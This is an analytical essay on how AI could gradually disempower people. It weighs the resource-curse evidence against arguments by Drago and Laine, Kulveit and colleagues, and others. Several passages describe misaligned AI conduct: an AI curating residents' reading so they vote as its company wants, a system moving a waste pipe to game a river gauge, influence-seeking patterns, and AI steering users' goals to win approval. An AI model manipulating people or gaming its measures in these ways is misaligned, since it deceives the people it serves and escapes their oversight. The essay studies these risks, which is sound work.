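Control implies influence because whoever brings about the outcome has to find out what a person wants, normally from something she says or does. The obliging manager gives the councillor no vote, but it can listen to her complaints and see what she buys. If she had acted differently, it would have concluded that she wanted something else and acted on that. Even Sen's unconscious patient presumably influenced the treatment by making their wishes known beforehand.

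The exception would be a machine that read people's wants directly from their bodies. Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, imagines North Korea making its citizens wear bracelets that measure blood pressure and brain activity, so it can detect anger at the leader. A kinder government might use such bracelets to give people what they wanted regardless of what they said or did, in which case they would have control without influence.

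Agency also needs a little influence, because people can't act on their judgement if nothing they do makes a difference. Whether welfare needs agency depends on whether autonomy is part of a good life. Someone who thinks it is might still accept the king's life while he is two, because nobody expects autonomy from a two-year-old, but would worry if he lived the same way at forty.

The king and the enslaved worker also show that people can be highly relevant even if they have no say in how others use them and can't freely withdraw. The king can't abdicate, and the worker risks a whipping if she refuses to work. Her relevance would give her bargaining power only if she could withhold her work and survive.

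### Wants that somebody else planted

Under the test for control, it doesn't matter why people want what they want. Suppose the city's AI starts to carry out every majority vote exactly, but also chooses what residents read. The company behind it wants to build over the park. For years the AI shows residents articles about crime in parks, until most of them want the park gone. They vote to build over it, and the AI carries out the vote.

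The residents pass the test, because a vote to keep the park would have saved it. The company passes too, because if it had wanted the library site instead, the residents would have read arguments against the library and voted to give it up. The residents' control over the park is hollow because the company controls what they want.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* separates two ways of losing power, "goals intact and hands tied" and "hands free and aim moved". The residents fit the second, because they can still act but want something different. The paper's theorems cover only the first, but its index measures results against what a person wanted at the start. By that standard, the residents have lost the park they originally wanted. The same standard would record a loss for a man who gave up drinking at an adviser's suggestion and is glad he did. Telling the two cases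 apart requires judging which changes of mind were people's own, and theories of autonomy differ on that.

Sharma and colleagues make this judgement part of their definition. They accept that people can act effectively on values that aren't their own, but they don't call this empowerment. Someone who lets another decide, however, isn't necessarily disempowered, as long as she isn't misled and her actions still fit her values. The swing voter could therefore count as less disempowered than the residents, even though she read nothing and they argued, voted and won.

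Giving someone a new want is also different from strengthening one they already have. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbots may select material that pushes voters further in the direction they were already leaning, leaving them more confident without having learned much. Those voters' wants are still their own, but they may be slower to notice when those wants no longer make sense.

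### What "well off but irrelevant" leaves out

"Well off but irrelevant" doesn't fully describe the city's residents. Two cities could be equally rich, with machines doing all the work in both, and still differ in most of what matters politically.

Private life is one difference between the two cities. Residents of the first might choose their homes, partners and studies, while an AI assigns all three in the second. Nobody needs anyone's labour in either city, so irrelevance can't explain the difference.

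They could also differ in who owns what. Residents might own the machines, their homes or nothing at all, and ownership can be divided. Wright gives the example of a factory whose owner can sell the machines and keep the profits, but must follow the state's safety rules and may have to hire only union members to run the machines. Similarly, a city could give its residents the income from the machines without any say in their use, or let them decide where the machines may dig without paying them anything.

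Harari warns that a "facade of free choice and free voting" could survive while the public controls less and less. One city might have only this facade, while votes in another might bind the AI. In a third, residents might be able to overturn a planning decision but not the budget. The index of human influence in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't show which decisions people can still contest, so two cities with the same score could differ on this too.

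Votes and property can also make people relevant again. If officials need votes to keep their jobs, residents who are useless as workers still have something to withhold, as the swing voter does. But if the AI carries out whatever the residents vote for and no official's career depends on the result, the residents collectively control the city even though nobody needs them. This arrangement is possible, whether or not it would last.

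The residents may not even be well off. In an American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% of people said that everyone needs a job to have purpose and dignity. If they are right, the residents are worse off than their incomes suggest. But having a job is different from being needed. The city could create a job that gave someone colleagues and a schedule without making anyone need her. A father of small children is needed whatever machines can do, even if he has no job.

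### Exploited or irrelevant?

According to Harari, the people who made the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions were vital to the economy but had no political power. Many supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016, he says, still had political power but feared they were losing their economic worth. He concludes that it is "much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation". The quotation site Quotewise attributes a stronger line to him, in which irrelevance is "something far worse".

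The table supports the claim about struggle. The enslaved worker can slow the harvest, but the city resident has no work to slow. Wright explains why this matters by distinguishing exploitation from what he calls nonexploitative oppression. In exploitation, one group gains from another's deprivation, excludes that group from productive resources such as land, and takes what its labour produces. In nonexploitative oppression, the last condition is missing, so the oppressors can do without their victims. European settlers took land from Indigenous people in both southern Africa and North America. In South Africa they relied on Indigenous farm labourers and miners. Settlers in North America didn't rely on Indigenous labour, so they could pursue genocide when Native Americans resisted.

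The sociologist Aage Sørensen objected that both situations create bitter conflicts of interest, so the distinction adds little. Wright replied that the conflict takes a different course when one side needs the other. For example, he expects exploiters to seek the consent of the people whose effort they need. Harari describes propaganda posters from the 1930s that fit this expectation, showing coal miners and steelworkers as heroes.

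Harari's "irrelevance" covers both people whose removal would benefit others and people whose removal would benefit nobody. Wright's conditions separate these two groups. Settlers wanted Native Americans' land, so they gained by removing them. The hermit is in the second group, and so are the city's residents until somebody finds a better use for their land or electricity.

Being needed also has a drawback, because it gives others a reason to keep you against your will. A feudal lord could pursue a serf who had run away to a town and bring him back by force, but nobody would go after the hermit, since no one depends on him.

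The cases in the table count against the claim that irrelevance is worse. The resident and the heir are far better off than the enslaved worker, and the hermit probably is too. The claim could still be true of people who lose other things along with their relevance. Frederick Douglass describes such a case in *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave*. He writes that when his grandmother grew old and her owners found her "of but little value", they built her a hut in the woods and left her to support herself there alone. He was writing from a distance and didn't know whether she was still alive.

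Her owners had exploited her for most of her life, and by his account she was worse off once they had no use for her. Her life then looked much like the hermit's, alone in a hut with nobody depending on her work. But the hermit chose his hut and can walk to the village when he runs out of food, while she was frail and had no choice. The city's residents are as unnecessary to others as she was, so something other than their usefulness must keep them comfortable.

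## Does losing economic relevance lead to losing control and welfare?

Some writers on AI think that people who lost economic relevance would eventually lose control and welfare too. In their view, rulers and firms treat people well because they need their work, taxes and loyalty. People who were no longer needed would first lose their say, because nobody would have to listen to them, and then their livelihood, because nobody would have to pay for it. These writers doubt that anything else would keep people comfortable for long.

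### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give the fullest version of this argument. They name it after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to do worse by their citizens than countries with more varied economies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms take on fewer junior staff, then lay people off from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards. Drago and Laine imagine an AI that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. A firm that kept its juniors out of loyalty would lose to one that didn't.
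2. Money replaces talent. Investors now depend on a few gifted people, who are hard to find and may turn them down. Anyone with enough computers could copy a gifted AI, so people without capital would lose the usual ways of getting ahead.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from AI companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.
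4. Spending on people stops paying for itself. Schools and roads now make workers more productive, which raises tax revenue. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to fund the school.
5. People can't force anyone to reconsider. They have no work to withhold and little money to spend, and a government with AI surveillance and armed drones need not fear a revolt.

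On this account, people lose their wages before they lose their say, and lose public services last.

Drago and Laine think powerful organisations care about people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can remove rulers through votes or credible threats. The first four steps of the argument deal only with the money. A resident who pays no tax can still vote against the council, so the argument needs another reason to think her vote would lose its effect. Drago and Laine rely partly on competition between states. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that let them reinvest the money, and voters might then have to choose between their income and their country's security.

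### Oil and democracy

Oil is the nearest thing to a test, because a government that lives on oil money needs little from its people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether such governments were less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each government on democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil by the country's fuel exports as a share of national income. He then estimated how well oil reliance predicted the democracy score five years later, allowing for average income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, the year and the country's earlier score.

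By his estimate, a state that relied on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did in 1995 would lose 1.5 points because of it. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm goods did not. This fits the argument about relevance, because farming employs far more people and brings governments less money. Oil also had a larger effect in poor countries. A discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

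Kuwait differs from Sweden in much more than oil, which weakens the comparison. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their 2011 challenge on comparisons of this kind, using data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually. More resource wealth seemed to go with less democracy in only eight of them, and with more democracy in 19.

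Andersen and Ross (2014) answered with the same data in *The big oil change*. They pointed out that no country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and that foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry. They cite a study that puts the governments' share of oil profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974. If oil harms democracy by giving rulers an independent income, we shouldn't expect much harm before these takeovers.

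Andersen and Ross also objected to judging oil states only against their own past. Many did become more democratic, but only a comparison with other countries can show whether oil held them back. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the gap was fivefold.

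This time the effect remained after accounting for lasting differences between countries, but it was modest. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years with the change set at 1980 in the model, and by 4.7 points with it set at 1984. Among oil producers after 1984, oil explained about 3% of the variation in the scores.

The timing supports the general idea behind the intelligence curse, since oil seems to have mattered only once rulers controlled the money. But Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that the takeovers caused the change. Oil money also pays for police and political favours, so these studies can't isolate the effect of rulers not needing people. A ruler might use that money to crush opposition even if he still needed everyone's labour.

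A bigger problem with applying the results to AI is that the intelligence curse is partly a prediction about existing democracies, which oil may not make less democratic. Andersen and Ross cite research in which oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Drago and Laine themselves mention a study in which most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

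### Taxes, armies and the vote

If rulers listen to people because they need their taxes, people should gain a say when taxes rise and lose it when taxes fall. Historians have argued that people in early modern England and France demanded representation because their kings were trying to tax them. Ross describes similar research on the Middle East, which found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. It also found that a fall in foreign aid and in money from workers abroad led to more pressure for representation in Jordan in the 1980s.

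The political scientist John Waterbury doubted that taxing people leads them to demand democracy, because he found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but no such demands. Taxpayers can threaten to withhold money, but they may need a parliament or some other way to bargain together before that gives them any control.

Armies have also needed people. Drago and Laine cite an argument that bronze weapons concentrated power because bronze was scarce, which let a small elite in chariots dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread more widely.

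Mass conscription seems to have had a similar effect on the vote in some countries. Britain began conscription in 1916, and in 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21. Parliament clearly had military service in mind, because it let men vote at 19 if they had served in the war and barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam and campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote.

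Other cases fit less well. The British act of 1918 gave women the vote only if they were over 30, though many of the women who had made the shells were younger. Prussia conscripted men for a century while the votes of the rich counted for far more than those of the poor. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without fighting in any war.

The end of conscription is more relevant to AI. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. Britain's last conscripts left the army in 1963, and the government didn't take anyone's vote away. Rights can therefore outlast the need that helped people win them. But both countries still needed these people as workers and taxpayers, so we can't tell whether the rights would have lasted if the countries hadn't needed these people at all.

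### Norway and the Gulf

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, over $300,000 for each citizen, and Norwegians are among the healthiest, richest and freest people in the world. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy it.

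Norway is weaker evidence than it looks, because Norwegians still do much of the country's work and most of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil. At a 3% return, the oil fund would pay each Norwegian about $9,000 a year, which isn't enough to live on there. Norway's voters have shown they can control a windfall, but they have never had to do it without leverage as workers.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a more revealing pair. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, political scientists whom Drago and Laine quote, note that both countries earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had remained under a single autocrat since then. Oman expanded its public services and cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the rate fell only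 from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan had faced a long rebellion in the south, and he needed people's loyalty even if he didn't need their taxes. Omanis therefore had strategic relevance without much economic relevance. Drago and Laine object that a ruler who gives way to threats can change his mind later, and that AI may make it easy to spot a revolt and put it down. Both objections are reasonable, but they concern the loss of strategic relevance, which needn't happen when people lose their jobs.

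An economy can depend on people who have little political control. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, migrant workers do most of the private-sector work and make up most of the population, but they can't vote, and their right to stay usually depends on having a job.

| | Does the economy need their work? | Do they have a say in government? | How do they live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Norwegian citizens** | Yes | Yes | Very well |
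| **Gulf citizens** | Much less | Little | Mostly well |
| **Migrant workers in the Gulf** | Yes | None | Often badly |
| **Most people in Equatorial Guinea** | Little | Little | In poverty |

In the Gulf, citizenship matters more to people's welfare than being needed, because it decides who shares in the oil money. Citizens therefore live better than migrants, even though the migrants' work is needed more. But the citizens' comfort doesn't show that they could resist if a ruler decided to stop sharing the money.

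### People whom nobody needs today

Rich countries support millions of people who don't work. Some of them have other kinds of leverage, since pensioners vote in large numbers and children will be workers one day. Severely disabled people who will never have a job are a better counterexample to the idea that people must be economically useful to be treated well. They are too few to decide many elections, and their care costs far more than any government could hope to recover from them. Yet they have legal rights and an income, and in many countries both have improved over the past century.

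Defenders of the causal claim can reply that people who are needed protect those who aren't. Suppose a resident of the town has been severely disabled since birth, and the cooperative's members voted long ago to pay for her care. Her brother drove a harvester, and other members had relatives like her or knew that an accident could leave them in her position. The managers couldn't have cut her care without angering the people who brought in the crop.

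Nazi Germany shows how much this protection can matter. The government murdered disabled people, whom its propaganda presented as a burden on everyone else. In August 1941, after relatives and churchmen had protested, Hitler stopped the gassings at the special killing centres, though hospital staff went on killing patients by starvation and with drugs. Historians disagree about how much the protests influenced him. But a government at war had reason to worry about what soldiers' families thought, and it might have ignored the protests if it hadn't needed the protesters' loyalty.

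When nobody in the town is needed, the managers lose nothing if the brother is angry. He can still vote for her care, but he now depends on the same rules as she does. The reply is therefore right about leverage, and it means that the protection some groups have today doesn't prove everyone would be safe.

It leaves out why he wanted to protect her, though. He loved her, and other members may have thought protecting her was only fair. Those motives don't depend on anyone's usefulness, and whoever controls the machines could have them too. But those few owners or officials would have to care about strangers, whereas in a town of workers it was enough for most people to care about their own families.

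### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička faults gradual accounts for leaving out resistance. He thinks people would fight back long before they reached this point, and he points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The workers AI displaces now are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI.

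Jedlička also argues that a forecast can change whether the predicted event happens. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If enough people expect AI to make them powerless, they may start a movement that prevents it. Jedlička calls a reaction strong enough to redirect the development of AI a "social singularity", and he thinks it could come before AI reaches the level that people fear.

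Resistance should work best early on, while employers still need people's work. The writers' strike put pressure on the studios because the studios needed scripts. If the town's farmhands had struck before the machines arrived, they would have had the whole harvest to bargain with. A well-founded fear of losing relevance could therefore be enough to stop people from losing control. But they would have to act on a forecast, while most of them still had jobs and the new machines were making many things cheaper.

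The historical cases are less encouraging. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The British government sent troops against the Luddites, and textile machines spread despite the attacks. He also accepts that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. Resistance can even speed up the process it opposes, if an employer responds to a strike by automating or a government responds to a riot by buying more surveillance.

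His critique makes a smooth loss of power less believable, but it doesn't show who would win the conflict. He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, with its stronger job protection and social security, may absorb the shock better than others. That counts against a single worldwide forecast, but some countries could still go the way Drago and Laine fear.

### Possible, likely or impossible to block

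People who say that losing economic relevance leads to losing control and welfare may mean that it can, that it probably will, or that nothing could stop it from doing so. They need different evidence for each claim.

Equatorial Guinea comes close to proving that economic irrelevance can lead to people having little control or welfare. Its government has lived for decades on oil income that its people hardly help to produce, and most of them have neither power nor money. But they had little of either before the oil, so the country is better evidence that people who aren't needed economically can fail to gain control than that they can lose it. *The Resource Curse Revisited* (The Monkey Cage, 2011) argues that resource income can distort a country's politics but need not always do so.

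It is much harder to say whether the link is likely. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* suggests that oil may harm democracy only in certain periods or places. The United States and Canada became industrial powers partly thanks to income from natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. If this record is a guide, the citizens of an established democracy would have a good chance of keeping control.

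But oil may be a poor guide to AI. An oil state still needs soldiers, officials and doctors, and its rulers know that the oil will run out. AI could replace all these workers and keep improving. No country has ever been able to do without the work of nearly all its people, so we can't use the oil studies to estimate how likely a democracy would be to survive that change. The studies do give people in dictatorships a reason to worry, since income from AI could help their rulers stay in power.

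The least plausible claim is that nothing could stop a loss of economic relevance from leading to a loss of control and welfare, and Drago and Laine reject it. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, to put it in the hands of ordinary users, and to align it with each user's wishes. They also want stronger democratic institutions. All of these could help, though most have to be in place before people lose their leverage.

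Laws and widespread ownership both depend on someone to enforce them, and AI could replace the clerks and police officers who might refuse to help a ruler seize the residents' shares. But AI systems could also protect people if their developers built them to refuse unlawful orders. If the council's chair told such a system to cut off her critics' water, it would refuse, as an engineer might have done. The residents would then be safe even though nobody needed them, as long as the chair couldn't have the system retrained.

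Competition between states remains the most serious obstacle, but it threatens welfare less than it threatens control. In the earlier example of an economy with 1 million units of machine compute, paying each of 1,000 people what they used to earn would cost about 1% of output, so a rival that saved this money would gain very little. The cost could be much higher if people also needed land or energy that the machines could use. A low cost doesn't guarantee that a government will support its people, since Equatorial Guinea's rulers could have afforded to look after theirs too, but it does mean that a willing government could afford to.

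Letting people make decisions may cost far more. If the town's council takes three weeks to debate a contract that a rival's AI system would sign in a second, the buyer will go elsewhere. The council could keep paying its residents generously and still face repeated pressure to let them decide less.

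## Which kinds of loss do arguments about gradual disempowerment rely on?

If the town's council decides less each year while the residents stay comfortable, the residents are losing influence and probably control, but perhaps no welfare. Some arguments about gradual disempowerment count this as a catastrophe in itself, while others count it only as a step towards poverty or extinction. Many begin with a different loss, usually relevance, so they need extra premises to get from one loss to the next. Two people who agree about what AI will do to jobs can still disagree about the conclusion if only one of them accepts those premises.

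### Six claims about society

Kulveit and colleagues set out their argument as six claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. People's actions influence economies, governments and other large systems. These systems are at present "fairly aligned", meaning that they mostly produce what people want.
2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and the systems' dependence on human work and thought.
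3. If the systems come to depend less on people, people will be less able to keep them aligned in either way, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward results that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others.
6. If they all become more misaligned, people will probably end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the extreme, they might be unable to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

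Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. Alignment in this sense is a kind of success, because it depends only on what people get and not on why they get it. Their conclusion, however, is about a loss of influence, and the process that leads to that loss starts with a loss of relevance.

Their example of buying coffee involves all three. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because growers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because she does useful work. She gets the coffee she wants, her purchases influence what the café sells, and her job makes her relevant to her employer. These go together for most people, which makes them easy to confuse. A customer who lives on dividends, however, gets the same coffee and has the same influence over the café, although nobody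 needs her work.

### From being needed to having a say

In claim 3, a loss of relevance leads to a loss of influence. This is reasonable in the economy as long as people live on wages, because someone who loses her wages has less to spend. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, so a large fall in it would change what most firms produce and for whom.

If people had another income, the argument would also have to show that this income wouldn't last or would reduce their influence in some other way. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would reduce their influence. Governments now depend on taxes from their citizens, and paying citizens an income from AI profits would reverse that dependence. Redistribution would therefore improve people's economic position but weaken their influence over the state, just when the state had less need of them. This is a good reason to worry about payments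 that a government can stop at will, but a weaker objection to ownership that officials can't easily take away.

For voting, the argument needs the further premise that elections only work if governments also need voters as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. The history of oil states and conscription suggests that being needed helps people gain a say in government. It does not suggest that they lose that say once nobody needs them. Kulveit and colleagues say that the protection people get from being needed is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent. That is true, but for the same reason nobody knows how well votes and laws would work without it.

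### From having a say to getting what one wants

Claim 3 also infers a loss of success from a loss of influence. But residents under the like-minded manager had no influence over the harvest and still got what they wanted 95% of the time. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that AI-run systems will stop satisfying people once people can't make them do so.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society as a whole could drift even if developers built AI systems that do what people want and each system followed its instructions. The four cooperatives in the valley drifted in this way, but people made all the cooperatives' decisions, so such drift isn't evidence that people have lost influence to AI.

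The case for drift is more specific in culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems kept an ideology going, it could survive even after ruining the people who followed it.

In culture, though, it is hard to say what counts as drift. Culture shapes what people want, so a culture that taught everyone to like whatever it produced would be perfectly aligned by Kulveit and colleagues' definition. They notice this in a footnote and reply that we can still ask how different cultures affect human welfare. This sensibly changes the standard from what people want to what is good for them, but it also gives "misaligned" a different meaning for culture than for the economy.

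Having influence doesn't guarantee success either. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would necessarily satisfy citizens better in the long run, because a state that followed every vote would be more exposed to harmful cultural changes. For example, when the residents voted to build over their park, more voting would only have given the company another way to get what it wanted.

### From bad results to powerlessness

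Claim 6 makes the reverse inference, that people can't influence systems that no longer satisfy them. Bad results alone don't justify this inference, because people may have had influence all along and used it badly. For example, a town may pollute its river for decades because the residents vote for cheap drains, then clean it up when they change their minds.

To complete the step, Kulveit and colleagues need to show that systems which serve people badly will also take away the means of correcting them. Claim 5 offers a mechanism, in which firms that gain by replacing people can use their profits to lobby for laws that make replacement easier, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing governments and attitudes to smoking. But many governments were eventually able to restrict smoking because voters, doctors and courts had power that didn't come from the tobacco companies. The argument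 is therefore much stronger if people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at about the same time, because they then can't use their influence over one to correct the others.

The wording of the conclusion is also too weak. People who could still riot or burn down a data centre would have influence over outcomes, just as the resident with the cigarette had influence over the harvest. Kulveit and colleagues presumably wouldn't find this reassuring. The word "meaningfully" suggests they have something closer to control in mind.

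### Is prosperity without influence a catastrophe?

The sixth claim could rely on either of two kinds of loss. If the catastrophe is that people can no longer feed themselves, it is bad because they lose welfare. Kulveit and colleagues defend this version by arguing that human flourishing takes a substantial part of the world's resources, so people who had permanently lost influence everywhere might also lose what they need to survive.

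But they also see an enormous loss in a prosperous economy that people no longer direct. They call it a loss of human potential, since almost all activity might consist of AI systems running calculations for purposes that don't matter to people, with resources that humanity could have used itself. So they do seem to count prosperity without influence over the economy as a catastrophe. They are more cautious about culture, where they write that the milder outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself". There they worry mainly that people who had lost influence over culture would be less able to resist harmful changes later.

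Lost potential can't be read off either an absolute or a relative measure, because it compares what people have with what they might have had. Suppose the residents command the whole of an economy worth 100. Thirty years later they command 200, but AI has expanded the economy to 10,000. They can do twice as much as before, and their share has fallen from 100% to 2%. How much potential they have lost depends on how the economy would have grown if they had stayed in charge:

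| Size of the economy if people had stayed in charge | What they have lost by giving up control |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,800 |
| 300 | 100 |
| 150 | Nothing; they are 50 better off |

Kulveit and colleagues accept that measures to limit AI's influence will often sacrifice some value, so they can't simply assume the top row. They could reply that being in charge is part of humanity's potential, whatever its effect on growth. But that reply depends on valuing control for its own sake, so a reader who cares only about how well people live has no reason to accept it.

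The appeal to potential relies on the philosopher Toby Ord, but his definition doesn't easily fit a gradual loss. Kasirzadeh quotes him as saying that an existential catastrophe must be a single event, "the decisive moment of human history". A gradual loss has no obvious moment of this kind, though there might still be a last day on which people could have reversed it, even if nobody noticed at the time.

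*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more explicit about the judgement involved. It counts a permanent loss of influence by prosperous people as an existential catastrophe only if the loss is extensive enough to curtail humanity's future. Deciding whether it is requires a view about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. In the paper's argument, people hand over authority, gradually lose influence, and then lose the means of restoring it. Because each step concerns influence, the argument doesn't have to show that one kind of loss leads to another, and most of the difficulty is in showing that the loss would be permanent.

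The paper also points out that total existential risk is the probability of existential outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale disaster plus the probability of those that don't. Gradual disempowerment can happen without such a disaster, so a forecaster who estimates only how likely AI is to cause a disaster and how likely people are to recover from it leaves out that part of the risk.

One could also define disempowerment more broadly, so that it includes a loss of influence by the values people endorse, even when people still hold all the positions of power. Factory farming might then be an example. Many people object to cruelty, but their objections have little effect on how firms raise animals, even though people run the firms.

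The broader definition has the drawback of depending on a theory of autonomy, which the narrower one doesn't need. Values that people once endorsed have often lost influence because people rejected them, as most have rejected the divine right of kings. To call only some of these losses of influence disempowerment, we would have to know which changes people made for themselves.

### Would a smaller loss be enough?

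We can test which losses an argument depends on by replacing them with a smaller one and asking whether the conclusion still follows.

In the first case, people lose only relevance. AI does all the work in the town, but the residents own the machines, the courts protect their title and the council can dismiss the system whenever it likes. This removes one of the two supports in claim 2 but leaves the other intact. The residents can still command resources and influence outcomes, so the conclusion is false of them. A defender of the argument would say that this town couldn't last. She may be right, but her reply relies on the premise that votes and property lose their power when nobody needs the people who hold them. Relevance matters in this argument because losing it causes other losses, and nothing in the six claims makes its loss bad in itself.

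Now suppose people lose only relative influence. AI-run towns appear across the region and grow rich, but the residents can still do everything they did before. They still command resources, so the sixth claim is false of them too. The appeal to lost potential might still apply if the residents could have used some of that new wealth themselves. The result would change if the new towns outbid the residents for land, but the residents would then have suffered an absolute loss.

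Other arguments begin with losses that have little to do with work. Kulveit and colleagues quote Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), where he suggests that machine learning will make us better at getting "what we can measure" and that this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". The town council, for example, might want a clean river but judge the system by the readings from one gauge. The system could then earn perfect readings by moving the waste pipe downstream of the gauge, even though the river would still be polluted.

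This would still happen if all the residents had indispensable jobs, so the argument doesn't depend on a loss of relevance. The council also still has influence, since the system would respond if the council moved the gauge. But it lacks control over the river, because the river's condition doesn't follow what the council wants. The other part of Christiano's argument does involve influence. He expects training to produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns. This could start with a loss of relative influence, but it becomes dangerous only when the patterns dominate.

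Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 scenario, which Kulveit and colleagues also quote, relies much more heavily on the loss of relevance. Automated companies trade faster with one another than with firms that employ people, until they form a closed "production web" that needs people neither as workers nor as customers. The companies then have no commercial reason to protect human wellbeing, and eventually they harm people. This outcome is bad because people lose welfare, and possibly their lives, so the argument can convince someone who sees no value in influence for its own sake. But the argument would fail if people lost only relevance, because laws could still restrain the companies. Critch and Russell's scenario includes a failure to agree on such limits, and they say that regulation and coordination are essential to prevent the outcome.

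### Many small harms and one collapse

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis begins with harms that researchers usually class as ethical or social, including manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, leaks of personal data, discrimination, surveillance and the displacement of workers. People could recover from any one of these harms, but together they weaken markets, institutions and trust until a modest shock spreads from one system to the next and causes an irreversible collapse.

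In the middle of this argument, people mainly lose resilience. Resilience falls outside the five kinds of loss but overlaps with control, because a group that can't cope with shocks can't reliably get what it wants. The collapse itself is bad because it harms people's lives and prospects. Kasirzadeh defines existential risk as the possibility of extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

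Her argument fails if people lose only relevance, since job losses are one item on a long list. A loss of relative influence isn't enough either. The collapse could come even if people kept full control until that day. For example, if the town's residents had freely chosen to run the pumps, the bank and the telephones on the same software, one failure could stop all three.

Kulveit and colleagues cite her work as related to theirs, but the two arguments can support opposite conclusions. A state whose AI systems prevent every crime and protest before it starts might be extremely resilient, which would make a collapse less likely but also make it harder for people to regain any influence they had lost.

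### When "agency" means several things

Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI systems that do what people intend will deplete human agency. They describe agency loss as losing the power to control present and future social, political and economic goals, which in this report's terms is mostly a loss of control.

Mitelut and colleagues' argument starts with an AI system that is rewarded when people approve of what it does. Complicated and changeable people are hard to predict, so the system gradually steers them towards simpler goals that are easier to satisfy. The researchers don't expect people to notice, because people can feel in control when they aren't. According to one theory from neuroscience, the feeling arises when the effects a person senses after acting match what her brain predicted. If an AI system has shaped her goals, her actions still have the effects she expects, so she feels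 as much in control as before.

People therefore lose autonomy first, while their success stays high, and lose control later. They can lose agency without becoming irrelevant. For example, a surgeon whom the whole town depends on could lose agency to the assistant on her phone. The argument also doesn't depend on whether AI gains a larger share of influence, as long as people keep their own goals and options.

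The weakest step is the claim that steering people is easier than satisfying them as they are. This is plausible for a system that recommends films, but some people resent being steered, and developers could penalise a system for changing its users' goals. Mitelut and colleagues present the loss as a necessary result of this kind of optimisation, but their simulations show only that it can happen.

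Mitelut and colleagues also hold that wellbeing requires agency, and their formula makes this nearly true by definition. It measures a person's agency by adding up the value of the goals open to her that promote her wellbeing. Each goal's value depends on how useful it is and how able she is to achieve it. Losing agency in this sense therefore always means losing some prospect of a better life. The formula doesn't account for who chooses among the goals, which helps explain their concession that people might be better off if AI chose for them.

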